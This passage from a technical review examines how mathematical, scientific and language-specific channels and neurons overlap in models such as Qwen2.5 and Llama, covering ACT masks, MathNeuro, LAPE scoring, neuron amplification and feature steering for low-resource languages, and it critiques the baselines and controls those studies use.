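Jin and colleagues compared four masks for Qwen2.5-7B, combining two subjects with two languages. Each mask holds the 17,505 channels (1%) with the largest activation difference between the mathematical model and the general one. The overlaps were:

| | English mathematics | English science | Arabic mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English science | 67.6% | | |
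| Arabic mathematics | 25.3% | 31.3% | |
| Arabic science | 21.0% | 26.5% | 80.9% |

Language separates these masks much more than subject does. Masks for two subjects in the same language share 74% of their channels on average, while masks for the same subject in two languages share 26%. Masks that differ in both also share 26%, so having the subject in common makes no difference on average once the language changes. English science overlaps more with Arabic mathematics than with Arabic science. If the masks contained a set of channels for mathematics in any language, the overlap between the two mathematics masks should stand out from the other cross-language pairs, but it hardly does.

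The problems differed between languages, but this can't account for most of the fall in overlap to about 25%, because the mathematics and science problems also differed from each other and their masks still overlapped by 67.6% in English and 80.9% in Arabic. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with translated copies of the same problems, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the different problems lowered the overlap between languages.

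The masks also have a common core. Jin and colleagues report how many channels each mask shares with the two masks in the other language combined, and these counts are enough to estimate it. English mathematics shares 4,434 channels with Arabic mathematics, 3,669 with Arabic science and 4,625 with at least one of the two. The number it shares with both is therefore

$$4{,}434 + 3{,}669 - 4{,}625 = 3{,}478$$

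The same calculation gives 2,958 channels that Arabic science shares with both English masks. Both groups lie within the 3,669 channels that English mathematics and Arabic science share, so between 2,767 and 2,958 channels, about 16% of each mask, must appear in all four. Four random masks would almost never share even one channel.

The core's function is unclear. It could support reasoning in both subjects and languages, or it could consist of channels with very large outputs, which would score high on any text. Scoring the channels on neutral text, such as English and Arabic news articles, would help distinguish these possibilities.

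News articles would also help explain the 80.9% overlap in Arabic. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math mainly on English and Chinese, so it may process any Arabic text differently from the general model. If so, the two Arabic masks would mostly locate a difference in how the models handle Arabic.

### Higher overlap in LLaMA-2

Jin and colleagues also compared three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B with the base model, using English problems in mathematics, science and code:

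| Fine-tuned model | Mathematics and science | Mathematics and code | Science and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-13B | 89.1% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| WizardLM-13B | 82.4% | 81.8% | 86.0% |
| WizardMath-13B | 89.4% | 85.9% | 89.2% |

WizardMath is the most informative case because its developers specialized it for mathematics. Its mathematics mask overlaps with its science and code masks about as much as in Tulu-2, which Jin and colleagues use as their science model. If the ranking isolated what mathematical training added, this overlap should be lower in WizardMath than in the other models. WizardMath's training probably shifted many of the same channels on all three kinds of text.

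These overlaps are higher than the 67.6% between English mathematics and science in Qwen2.5-7B. Differences in training and in the reference model may partly explain the gap. Jin and colleagues suggest that the output head, which takes up more of the LLaMA-2 masks, may also contribute.

### How the output head could distort the overlaps

The output head has one channel per vocabulary token. It accounts for 8.7% of the channels in Qwen2.5-7B but only 1.2% in LLaMA-2-13B (32,000 of about 2.58 million). Each LLaMA-2 mask has 25,817 channels, so two masks drawn entirely from the output head would have to overlap heavily.

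The formula from Zhou and colleagues, with the output head as one part and the rest of the model as the other, gives the overlap expected by chance:

| Share of each mask in the output head | Chance overlap, LLaMA-2-13B | Chance overlap, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 90% | 65% | 9% |
| All | 81% | 12% |

Jin and colleagues do not report what share of each LLaMA-2 mask lies in the output head. If almost all of it did, overlaps of 82% to 89% would be only slightly above chance, but the masks are probably more spread out, since large differences appeared throughout the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, clustering in the head couldn't explain even the lowest overlap, 21%.

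In Qwen2.5-7B, the output head could have the opposite effect and make two languages look more separate than they are. The two models' scores may differ most for Arabic words when they process an Arabic solution, and for English words when they process an English one. The masks would then contain different output-head channels because the vocabularies differ, even if the two languages used the same channels everywhere else.

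The head probably does not explain the whole gap. If English and Arabic mathematics shared none of their channels inside the head and 67.6% outside it, the same as the overall overlap between English mathematics and science, the total would depend on how much of each mask the head supplied. At 8.7%, in proportion to the head's size, the total overlap would fall only to 61.7%. To lower it to the observed 25.3%, the head would have to supply 63% of each mask. That seems unlikely, because Jin and colleagues found only slightly larger extremes in the head than elsewhere. This is still an inference, because they do not report the Qwen overlaps without the head, which would be a simple check.

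Vocabulary can also affect channels inside the network, because they respond to the token they are processing. Zhou and colleagues tested this by scoring neurons only on the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every group of text. In OLMoE, one of the six models, overlap between different groups rose from 24% to 48%. But overlap within groups also rose, and across all six models the difference between within-group and between-group overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size. The same tokens therefore activated different neurons in different contexts. A similar test for ACT would average only over the digits and equation symbols that English and Arabic solutions share.

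### Are the abilities "naturally disentangled"?

Jin and colleagues conclude that the channels for different abilities are "naturally disentangled". They base this mainly on the 20% to 30% overlaps between languages, and they acknowledge that two subjects in one language overlap more.

The description doesn't fit subjects. Copying the Arabic science channels into another model would also copy 81% of the Arabic mathematics mask. The description fits languages better, since roughly three-quarters of each mask is absent from the mask for the same subject in the other language, but an overlap of 21% is still 21 times the chance level.

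The separation between languages may also depend on mask size. In their experiments on restoring science ability, Jin and colleagues combined masks for nine languages. The combined 1% masks covered 4.73% of the model's weights, about halfway between the 1% expected from identical masks and the 8.6% expected from random ones. The combined 9% masks covered 11.35%, much closer to the 9% expected from identical masks than to the roughly 57% expected from random ones.

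These comparisons treat a mask's share of the weights as its share of the channels, which is only roughly right because channels differ in size. Even so, the 9% masks seem nearly the same in all nine languages. The top 9% may contain largely the same channels in each language, but ranked in different orders. Reporting the overlap at several mask sizes would show whether this explanation is right.

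### Evidence on subjects from other methods

Studies that score neurons within a single model find more separation between subjects than ACT does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if that neuron took its value from the other problem. They then selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

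The tasks fell into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Arithmetic, logic and code belong to formal reasoning, and mathematics shared substantially more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. The physical reasoning tasks cover everyday matters, such as whether a calm lake reflects more sunlight than plowed earth, so this comparison doesn't show how much mathematics overlaps with school science.

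The researchers also tested directly whether tasks depend on the same neurons, by replacing the selected neurons' values and scoring the model on every other task. Replacing the neurons for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal reasoning tasks and by 3.0% on tasks in other domains. This is better evidence of a division between subjects than overlap alone, because it shows which tasks lose accuracy. Li and Subramani found low specificity, but they removed a far larger part of the model, so the two results are compatible.

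Zhou and colleagues also switched off a larger set for each subject, the top 10% of the neurons in the experts. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP to 0.4% or less in all six models, and removing the mathematics neurons reduced GSM8K scores to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points. However, they tested each set only on its own subject, so the mathematics neurons could be just as necessary for code.

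The measured overlap also depends on the type of unit. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons for mathematics, Python programming and general text. The Jaccard similarity across all three sets was 0.264 for neurons in attention blocks, about three times the figure for MLP blocks. Studies of MLP neurons alone will therefore tend to find more separation than studies that, like ACT, also count attention channels.

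A difference in task format can look like a difference in subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with other text on the same subject or in the same language, the masks overlapped by 35% on average. Masks for two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% to 67%. Some of the difference between Jin and colleagues' mathematics and science masks could also come from how the solutions are written.

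### The same mathematics in four languages

Shomali and colleagues used MathNeuro to examine whether models use the same weights for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi. They machine-translated GSM8K, MMLU and the reading test RACE from English into the other three languages, protecting the special symbols in the mathematics problems, and checked about 10% of the translations by hand. They then ran MathNeuro in each language on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, excluding weights that also ranked high for RACE or MMLU in that language. Finally, they compared the remaining sets of weights across languages.

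They repeated this for ten values of K, the percentage of top weights taken from each layer, between 0.0001% and 15%. They also removed quantitative subjects from MMLU, including physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, so that the subtraction would not discard weights for mathematics. The remaining weights may therefore include some that mathematics shares with science and code.

The languages shared part of their mathematics weights. Except in the first and last few layers, Jaccard similarity was well above the chance level, which Shomali and colleagues calculate as

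$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{2-p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of weights selected before the subtraction. For $p = 1\%$, this is about 0.5%. French and German had the most similar sets, and English and Hindi had less in common.

This chance level is probably too low. A MathNeuro score includes the size of the weight, which is the same in every language, so a large weight is more likely to be selected in all four. The subtraction removes many such weights, but those that just miss the cutoff for reading remain. A stricter baseline would apply the same selection to two unrelated subjects in two languages and measure how much the selected weights overlap.

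### A smaller set in Hindi

English had the most mathematics weights, followed by German and French, with Hindi last. Accuracy followed much the same order. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, solved 34.0% of the GSM8K problems in English, 23.5% in German, 18.5% in French and 14.5% in Hindi. Shomali and colleagues suggest that the model has a more distributed and resilient circuit for mathematics in English.

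MathNeuro starts with the same number of top weights in every language, so a language can end up with fewer only if the subtraction removes more. The Hindi set is therefore smaller because more of the top weights for Hindi mathematics were also top weights for Hindi reading, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has less capacity for mathematics in Hindi. Similarly, in the ACT results, mathematics and science shared more channels in Arabic than in English. In both studies, the kind of task made less difference to which weights or channels were selected in the language where the model was weaker.

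The size of the English set also complicates the comparisons between languages. German and French were both more similar to Hindi than English was. Shomali and colleagues consider the possibility that languages other than English share some weights that English does not. The result may also arise because a difference in size between two sets limits their Jaccard similarity. If the English set had 200 weights and contained all 100 of the Hindi weights, their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.5. A German set of 100 weights that contained 70 of the Hindi weights would score higher, at 70/130, or 0.54. Dividing the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set would remove this effect.

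### What removing the weights did

Shomali and colleagues then set each language's mathematics weights to zero and tested the model in that language. With K = 1% and RACE as the comparison task, the scores changed by these percentages of their original values:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, RACE | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, RACE | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
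| English | −96.2% | −2.1% | −97.3% | −2.9% | −98.0% | −4.7% |
| German | −92.3% | −1.2% | −94.9% | +3.1% | −97.1% | −4.0% |
| French | −90.8% | −6.3% | −95.7% | −0.7% | −97.9% | −7.5% |
| Hindi | −94.5% | −6.4% | −77.9% | −5.4% | −95.9% | −6.7% |

The selected weights were necessary for mathematics in all four languages. English was no more resilient to their removal than the other languages, but more weights were selected for English, so a fair test would remove the same number in each language.

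RACE is a weak control in Hindi. Llama-3.2-1B scored 29.9% on it before any weights were removed, and random guessing among four options gives 25%. Its score could therefore fall by only 4.9 points, or about 16%, before reaching chance, however much the removal damaged its Hindi.

Shomali and colleagues did not remove the shared weights and the language-dependent weights separately, or test the model in one language after removing another language's weights. Their results therefore show that each language's set of weights matters in that language, but not that the languages depend on the shared weights.

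### Does testing dependence reveal more sharing?

Jin and colleagues emphasize separation between languages, while Shomali and colleagues emphasize partial sharing, but both found partial overlap well above their simple chance levels. Comparing the figures directly would be misleading because the studies used different models, languages, units and measures of overlap. ACT compares two models, so it can miss a channel that both models use in the same way for English and Arabic mathematics. MathNeuro examines one model and could detect a weight in that channel. This difference alone could make the languages look more alike in MathNeuro's results.

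To test whether mathematics in one language depends on another language's weights, researchers could remove the English mathematics weights and score the model on mathematics in Hindi, then repeat this for every other pair. Shomali and colleagues found that damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of selected weights they removed, so the overlap between two sets gives a rough prediction. If 30% of the Hindi set were also in the English set, removing the English set should do at least about 30% as much damage in Hindi as removing the Hindi set. Greater damage would mean that Hindi mathematics depends on English weights that the Hindi ranking missed. Researchers would also need to test ordinary Hindi writing, because damage to the model's Hindi would lower its mathematics score.

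Another test would remove the shared and language-dependent weights separately, with the same number of weights in each set. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a version of this experiment for ordinary language processing. It identifies weights that were important in all three languages studied, and others that were important in only one. Setting the language-specific weights to zero did more selective damage than removing the shared core. The same experiment with mathematics problems would show whether mathematical ability in different languages depends on a shared core.

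Even a modest overlap between languages can affect performance. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which about 25% of the neurons active on Japanese tasks were also active on Chinese ones, and switching off the neurons specific to one language hurt performance in the other. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that the proportion of neurons shared across languages is larger in later generations of a model family and in models with stronger multilingual ability. The 25.3% overlap between English and Arabic mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore not hold for newer models.

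## How high-resource and low-resource languages differ

Fine-tuning may affect a model's weaker languages differently from its stronger ones. For mathematics problems in the 7B Qwen pair, Jin and colleagues measured how many of the top 1% of channels by activation difference were also in the top 1% by weight change. The overlap was 2.7% for Chinese and 4.7% for English, but 18.7% for Bengali, 20.5% for Swahili and 21.7% for Hungarian. Their other results only partly fit this pattern.

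### The overlap in eleven languages

Jin and colleagues compared the mathematical and programming versions of Qwen2.5 with the general-purpose model at two sizes, using mathematics (M) and science (S) problems. The table gives the overlap between the two top-1% masks, in percent:

| Language | Math 7B, M | Math 7B, S | Coder 7B, M | Coder 7B, S | Math 1.5B, M | Math 1.5B, S | Coder 1.5B, M | Coder 1.5B, S |
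|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| English | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Arabic | 5.6 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Thai | 5.8 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Korean | 9.7 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Japanese | 9.8 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Vietnamese | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
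| Telugu | 15.7 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Bengali | 18.7 | 14.4 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Swahili | 20.5 | 4.1 | 17.1 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Hungarian | 21.7 | 21.1 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

Each pair of models has only one weight-change mask, so differences between languages within a pair come from the activations. A high figure for Hungarian means that many of the channels whose activations shift most on Hungarian text also had large weight changes.

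The retrained channels may still shift on English text even when the overlap for English is low. A mask includes a fixed number of channels, the ones that shift most. If thousands of other channels shift even more on English text, they displace retrained channels from the mask, and the overlap falls even if the retrained channels shift as much as before.

In the two 7B pairs, Chinese has the lowest overlap in all four columns, Hungarian has the highest, and Bengali is always in the top three. The languages also fall in a similar order on mathematics problems in both pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would be the same order).

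But the amount of training text does not explain the order well. Hungarian has much more text online than Swahili, Bengali or Telugu. Thai's share of PaLM's training data was a tenth of Chinese's, yet its overlap in the 7B mathematical model is only about a point above English's. Swahili's overlap drops from 20.5% on mathematics to 4.1% on science, which is below English's.

The pattern also mostly disappears in the smaller models, where every figure lies between 4% and 10%. Chinese is among the four highest languages in every 1.5B column. On mathematics problems, the language rankings for the 1.5B and 7B mathematical models have a rank correlation of only 0.30.

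### Lost ability, word pieces or bad translation

One possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math got worse at languages missing from its training text, which was mainly English and Chinese. The retrained weights would then disrupt the processing of Bengali or Hungarian, and the retrained channels would show large shifts in those languages.

The science scores that Jin and colleagues report give little sign that lost ability raised the overlap. Across the nine languages other than English and Chinese, the loss in accuracy is almost unrelated to the overlap (rank correlation 0.08). Vietnamese lost the most, falling from 30.6% in the general model to 11.2% in the mathematical one, but its overlap is 8.3%. Hungarian lost 13.1 points and has an overlap of 21.1%. This evidence is weak because the mathematical model scored below chance in all nine languages, and much of the loss may therefore come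 from answer format.

This explanation also fits Swahili mathematics poorly, because the general model had little ability to lose. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 95.2% on MGSM in English and 15.2% in Swahili. The large activation differences on Swahili mathematics may therefore have less to do with mathematics than with two models failing to read Swahili in different ways.

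Another possible explanation is token length. Qwen's tokenizer splits Swahili, and especially Bengali and Telugu, into many more tokens than English, and these shorter tokens could make the average depend more on channels that assemble words. Among the three low-resource languages, though, the order in the 7B mathematical model is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Overlap on mathematics is highest for Swahili, which has the fewest tokens, and lowest for Telugu, which has the most.

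The remaining possible explanation is translation quality. Telugu allows a limited test, because Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate the mathematics questions and the weaker GPT-4o-mini for the science questions. If bad translation raised the overlap, the overlap should be higher for science. It is slightly higher in three of the four pairs, but in the 7B mathematical model it is much lower, at 8.3% for science against 15.7% for mathematics. The difference in subject could also hide an effect of the translator.

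Neither tokenization nor translation alone can explain the results. The 1.5B and 7B models were given the same text and use the same tokenizer, but only the 7B models show the wide spread. The same Swahili science text gives 4.1% in the 7B mathematical model and 14.3% in the 7B programming model.

Some fairly cheap experiments would separate the three explanations:

- To test for lost ability, researchers could compare both models with the base model and measure mathematics accuracy in all 11 languages. The overlap should rise with the accuracy lost since the base model.
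- To test the word pieces, they could score only the digits and equation symbols. If the gap between English and Bengali disappeared, the pieces would be a likely cause.
- To test translation, they could have professionals retranslate a few hundred solutions and see whether the masks change.

Researchers could also restrict the text to problems that the general model solves in the language being studied. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, warn that when a model understands its input poorly, it may activate neurons for unfamiliar or noisy text instead of neurons for the language. They therefore built part of their test material from word pairs that the model could already translate correctly. Keeping only the Swahili mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solves would leave about one in seven,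 so researchers would need many more problems.

### Scoring neurons by language

Activation differences compare two models, while other studies search a single model for neurons that respond to particular languages. Most of these studies use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. An MLP neuron counts as active when its activation function outputs a value above zero.

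To calculate the score, a researcher runs text in several languages through the model and records the share of tokens $p_k$ at which the neuron is active in each language $k$. Dividing these shares by their total gives proportions $q_k$ that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Entropy is highest when the proportions are equal and zero when one language has all the activity, so a low score marks a language-specific neuron. With three languages, the scores might look like this:

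| Neuron | Active in English | Active in Thai | Active in Swahili | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.10 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 36% | 0.39 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.39 |

Neuron A responds equally to all three languages, so it gets the highest possible score. Neuron B responds mostly to Swahili. Neuron C has the same proportions as B but is almost never active, so the method discards it for falling below a minimum activity level, often the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. Researchers then keep the neurons with the lowest scores, usually the bottom 1%.

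Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score depends on which languages are compared. Suppose a researcher adds Zulu, a relative of Swahili, and neuron B is active at 36% of Zulu tokens too. Its LAPE rises from 0.39 to 0.90, and it may no longer count as language-specific, although the model has not changed. Mondal and colleagues also tried a score that does not need a set of languages, based on how often a neuron exceeds a high percentile of its activations. This score selected largely different neurons.

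### More neurons for smaller languages

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied LAPE to four models, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of six languages. Persian and Danish, the lower-resource languages, had more language-specific neurons than English. Namazifard and Galke suggest, in line with Tang and colleagues' work, that models use more of their capacity for underrepresented languages.

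The short list for English could also mean that English shares most of its neurons with other languages. LAPE counts only the neurons that a language uses and most others don't. English names, quotations and loanwords appear in text in every language, and much of a model's general processing developed on English. A neuron that is useful for English is therefore likely to be active in Danish and Persian as well, which raises its entropy and keeps it off the English list.

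The number of neurons also varies a lot among smaller languages. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to 12 such languages and kept the lowest-scoring 5% of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 6,020 neurons for Welsh, 5,033 for Icelandic and 4,625 for Nepali, but only 1,743 for Macedonian and 1,150 for Georgian. They suggest that the complexity of the languages and the quality of the text may explain the range.

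Many of these neurons are selected for more than one language. The 12 lists have 37,547 entries but draw on at most 22,938 neurons (5% of the model's 458,752), so each selected neuron is on at least 1.6 lists on average. Related languages, such as Slovak and Slovenian, share more neurons than others do.

The LAPE counts can be consistent with the results of Shomali and colleagues, who found the most mathematics weights in English and the fewest in Hindi. LAPE excludes neurons that other languages also use, while MathNeuro excludes weights that other tasks in the same language also use. A model could easily have many neurons that respond only to Hindi and few weights that are used for Hindi mathematics but not for Hindi reading.

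### Turning the neurons up

If a model has a set of Swahili neurons, increasing their activity might improve its Swahili. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues tried this with 18 languages in six models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025). They averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence of a reference text, then fixed the neuron at its highest sentence average.

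When models could complete a sentence in its original language or another one, amplifying the other language's neurons shifted their preference toward that language about 90% of the time or more. When the amplified neurons matched the language of the questions, average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests changed little, by between −0.8 and +1.3 points depending on the model and the test. When the neurons belonged to a different language, accuracy fell in nearly every case, by up to 7.2 points.

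Translation from English gives a good idea of what the neurons do. Rahmanisa and colleagues used one prompt that named the target language and one that did not, and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Target language | Prompt names it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | No | 1.1 | 25.0 |
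| Indonesian | Yes | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | No | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Swahili | Yes | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Amplifying the Indonesian neurons did roughly what writing "Indonesian" in the prompt does. Amplification could not do the same for Swahili, because the model can barely translate into Swahili. Among the exceptions was Gemma2-9B, a Google model, which improved from 12.2 to 14.9 in Swahili with a prompt that named the language. Overall, the neurons seem to control which language the model uses much more than how well it uses it.

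### Why two training experiments disagree

Mondal and colleagues tested whether language-specific neurons could help transfer a fine-tuned task from English to other languages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks: XNLI, in which the model judges how two sentences relate, and XQuAD, in which it answers questions about a passage. They tested the models in Vietnamese, Hindi, and either Urdu or Chinese, while replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with typical values from Wikipedia text in that language.

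On XNLI, the best results were about the same as the unmodified model's. Setting the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to their average values changed accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On XQuAD, the same intervention reduced exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 10%. A score that gives credit for partial matches fell less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers were probably still close to correct.

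Zeroing the neurons made the models worse at predicting text, but often had little effect on their task performance. Overwriting the neurons with other fixed values sometimes did more damage. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the neurons also carry information about the task, which a fixed value erases.

After LoRA training limited to the selected neurons, accuracy on XNLI was still 80.1% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8% in Urdu. Training random neurons worked about as well.

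Gurgurov and colleagues got a different result. They trained only the weights of the LAPE neurons for each of their 12 languages, which made up 0.2% to 1% of the model. Average results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. Translation is the average of four BLEU scores, Belebele tests reading comprehension, and SIB-200 tests topic classification. The general score covers six English tests, including MMLU.

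| Weights trained | Translation | Belebele | SIB-200 | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 63.1 |
| All | 9.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 20.7 | 56.6 | 33.4 | 56.1 |
| (IA)³ | 19.2 | 64.3 | 42.2 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 22.1 | 59.8 | 34.1 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 22.4 | 66.8 | 44.9 | 63.0 |

Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the limited gains in the earlier study partly to its use of LoRA, and to its choice of languages, which they call high-resource. Mondal and colleagues call the same languages low-resource. A more important difference is probably the training text:

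| | Mondal and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English task examples | Up to 100 million tokens in the target language |
| Weights trained | LoRA on the neurons, plus the attention layers | The neurons' own weights |
| Tests after training | XNLI | Translation, comprehension, topic |
| Goal | Carry a task over from English | Improve the language itself |

A neuron chosen because it is active on Urdu and rarely on English will be mostly inactive during training on English examples. Its weights have little effect on the model's errors, so training hardly changes them. The failure to improve Urdu by training on English text is therefore weak evidence about whether training on Urdu text would help. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every version, which may have been enough to learn the task regardless of which neurons were trained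 with them.

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Training random neurons raised translation scores by 3.7 points and training language neurons raised them by 4.0, so the choice of neurons made little difference on translation. More than 90% of the overall advantage of training language neurons comes from Belebele and SIB-200, where training random neurons lowered scores. The general score shows the same contrast. The main benefit of training language neurons seems to be that it harms less of the model.

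That benefit makes sense if the neurons are mostly inactive on English text, but it may also come from their location. Most of the language neurons are in the upper layers, which may be safer to retrain, while the random neurons were drawn evenly from all layers. A better control would be random neurons that match the language neurons' count in each layer, or the neurons of an unrelated language. If training the Welsh neurons on Estonian text worked as well as training the Estonian ones, the selection method would be finding neurons that are safe to change, not ones specific to Estonian.

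Full fine-tuning left the model far worse than it was before training, so it is an easy method to beat here. Training the language neurons improved on the original model by 3.5 points on average, but the results varied widely by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maltese and Estonian gained more than 8 points, while Georgian lost 1.1. In Mistral Nemo, Maltese gained 17.7 points and Slovenian lost 2.4. Languages with less text tended to gain more, probably because the model had more left to learn.

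### Borrowing from English

Xu and colleagues used neurons that languages share to pick a bridge language, which they named in the prompt when asking a model to work between two other languages. For example, telling Llama 3 to go through English raised its accuracy on Arabic-to-Hebrew word translation from 47.0% to 64.5%.

Across 15 language pairs, the method improved word translation by an average of 6.0% and reading comprehension by 5.3% compared with a plain prompt. In Llama 3, it picked English for nine of the 15 pairs, so naming English could account for much of the improvement even without using the neurons.

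Song and colleagues made a more direct attempt in August 2026. Their hypothesis is that a model already has the computations for solving a problem, but a low-resource language triggers them too weakly. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features chosen from thousands. Each feature has a strength and a direction. Their procedure was:

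1. Find problems that the model solves in English but misses in, say, Korean.
2. Record the strongest feature at each token of both solutions.
3. Keep features that appear in the correct English solutions and never in the wrong Korean ones.
4. Discard the more frequent half of these and the rarest tenth, since the most frequent ones often reflect general writing patterns.
5. For each remaining feature $f$, calculate $w_f$, its average strength in correct English solutions minus its average in correct Korean ones.
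6. While the model writes a Korean solution, add the same vector at layer 20 for every new token:

$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_f w_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The model's weights do not change, and its answers mostly stay in the target language.

The mathematics results, with English as the source, were:

| Test | Language | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
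|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Thai | 48.2% → 49.2% | 60.8% → 63.7% |
| MATH-500 | Korean | 49.2% → 52.4% | 65.0% → 66.6% |
| MATH-500 | Vietnamese | 48.2% → 51.8% | 63.7% → 66.6% |
| MGSM | Thai | 78.4% → 82.4% | 80.4% → 82.0% |
| MGSM | Korean | 76.4% → 78.4% | 79.6% → 80.0% |
| MGSM | Swahili | 75.6% → 79.2% | 15.2% → 19.6% |

All 12 scores rose, but each by only one to 11 problems, out of 311 in the multilingual MATH-500 and 250 in MGSM. Song and colleagues chose the features using right and wrong answers from the same benchmarks, so the gains on new problems could be smaller.

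The reported gains close 25% to 33% of the gap to the high-resource language, but this percentage depends heavily on which high-resource language is used. Qwen's rise from 63.7% to 66.6% in Vietnamese closes 29% of the gap to English. With Spanish as the source, Vietnamese also reached 66.6%, but this closes 69% of the gap to Spanish, because Qwen is worse at mathematics in Spanish than in English.

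The controls on Gemma give mixed support. Adding random features to the Vietnamese solutions raised the score to 52.3%, slightly more than the selected features did. In Thai, the selected features raised the score by 1.0 point, while random ones lowered it by 0.4. The selected features had a clear advantage only in Korean, where the score was 52.4% with them and 46.8% with random ones.

Suppressing the features during English problem solving gave stronger evidence that they matter. Suppressing the features selected for Korean lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to 50.2%, and suppressing those selected for Vietnamese lowered it to 52.1%. With random features suppressed, accuracy was about 55%. English problem solving therefore depends partly on the selected features, but this result does not show that they are sufficient to improve Korean or Vietnamese.

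Most of the features are not specific to English. Of the 28 selected for Korean, 25 were also active on Korean text, including features for quantities, totals and rates. They usually peaked at lower values in Korean, as the hypothesis predicts, but this could also happen if the autoencoder was trained on little Korean text and represents it less accurately.

Weak triggering cannot fully explain the gap with English in every language. Qwen's Swahili score is 80 points below its English one, and the added features recovered 4.4 of those points. The more likely problem for Qwen is poor comprehension of the question. Gemma scores 75.6% in Swahili, so its gap is much smaller.

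Even where a model has the knowledge, these experiments don't show why a language fails to trigger it. One possibility is that attention heads attend to the wrong tokens. If an English number is one token but its Swahili name is four, a head that fetches the number may pick up only part of it, and the MLP blocks then calculate correctly from an incomplete number. Adding a vector at layer 20 can't test this, because the vector combines the output of every earlier attention and MLP block. Researchers could instead train only the attention weights on problems in the target language, and compare the gain with that from training the same number of MLP weights on the same problems. If training the attention weights helped much more, and the model also improved on knowledge questions it had answered in English but failed in Swahili, misdirected attention would be a good explanation.

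## Which layers carry a skill learned in English into other languages

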